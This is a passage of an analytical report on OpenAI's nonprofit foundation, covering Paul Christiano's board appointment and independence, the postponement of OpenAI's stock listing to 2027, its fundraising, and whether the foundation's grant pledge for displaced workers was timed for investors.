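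There is other evidence of Christiano's independence. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he owned no OpenAI shares, so he would not profit if the foundation protected the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make that risk acceptable. Few companies that wanted a director only for appearances would choose one who says this in public.

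Some forum readers were still unhappy. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, was "sad and disappointed" and thought Christiano was giving up the freedom to describe AI companies honestly. Another replied that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and speak frankly inside them while others stay outside. Both were arguing about AI safety, which was also Christiano's reason for joining. He will sit on the safety committee, and he did not discuss jobs or grants in his statement. None of the three new directors came from a union or specialised in the labour market.

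### The listing moves to 2027

OpenAI's plans to go public had begun to slip within weeks of the pledge. In June, the month OpenAI announced its confidential filing, the press reported that it was leaning towards listing in 2027. Altman confirmed in September that the company would not list in 2026 and gave safety as a reason. In December the press reported that OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise money privately, but had cut its target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

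Safety is a plausible reason to delay the listing, but probably not the only one. A company that has just promised investors fast growth will find it harder to hold back a profitable model, and its share price would fall the same day if it did. But OpenAI was reportedly already leaning towards a 2027 listing three months before Altman cited safety. It had said in its June announcement that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. Analysts had also warned that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI might be competing for the same investors' money.

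The smaller fundraising target may mean that investors were less eager than OpenAI hoped or that OpenAI needed less cash, and it is hard to tell which from outside. The postponement also left a funding gap, because most of Amazon's promised investment, $35 billion, was due only when OpenAI went public or reached AGI.

### Selling shares before a listing

The foundation had already approved $1 billion of grants without a public market for its shares, so it did not need a listing to pay for the pledge. The delay therefore does not explain why the Economic Futures program had announced nothing.

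The delay is an obstacle to much larger grants. If the foundation still owned about 22% of OpenAI, its stake would be worth roughly $275 billion at the new valuation. A 5% annual payout, like the one the law requires of private foundations, would be nearly $14 billion, more than two-thirds of the amount OpenAI was trying to raise. The foundation and the company would be asking many of the same investors for money, and directors who serve both would have to choose which went first.

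The postponement also delays when the foundation could start selling shares on the stock market. If it agreed to hold its shares for six months after the listing, it could have started selling in March 2027 had OpenAI listed in September 2026, the earliest date in the May reports. If OpenAI lists between January and June 2027, the foundation could start between July and December, four to nine months later.

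OpenAI shares worth $250 million in the spring would be worth about $360 million at the December price, if investors accept it. A director could argue that the foundation will be able to help more people by selling later. But that argument applies every year the price is expected to rise, so it could justify waiting indefinitely. The shares could also fall, and someone who lost a job in June 2026 needs the money before 2028.

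The postponement also gave California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, more time to act on a request from the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. In May the coalition had asked him for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before any listing. With the listing in 2027, he could still order one before public investors bought shares on the existing terms.

### The delay and the pledge's timing

The delay weakens the claim that the foundation timed the pledge for investors, but less than it might seem. The claim depends on what the directors expected in May, when the press was reporting a listing as early as September. They could have planned the announcement with investors in mind before the listing was delayed.

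The June reports are more useful here because they came soon after the pledge. On 8 June OpenAI said that a listing might be "a while" away. The directors on both boards may have known in late May that the autumn date was unlikely, and if so, they had little reason to rush out a pledge for shareholders' benefit. If they still expected to list in September, the timing remains suspicious.

The foundation's later behaviour also does not look like a publicity campaign. OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion from private investors late in the year, and news of the first grants to displaced workers would have helped its image. Instead, the foundation's announcements that autumn were about cities, farmers and community groups. The May headlines may already have given the company the publicity it wanted, but a foundation that cared mainly about appearances would probably have made at least one grant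 for a laid-off worker by December.

The first grants may now come closer to the listing than the pledge did. To list in the first half of 2027, OpenAI would have to publish its registration statement some weeks earlier, perhaps as early as the winter. If the foundation announces its initiatives by 31 December, its own deadline is enough to explain the date. If the announcement slips into the spring and coincides with the prospectus, critics will have a stronger case about the timing than they had in May.
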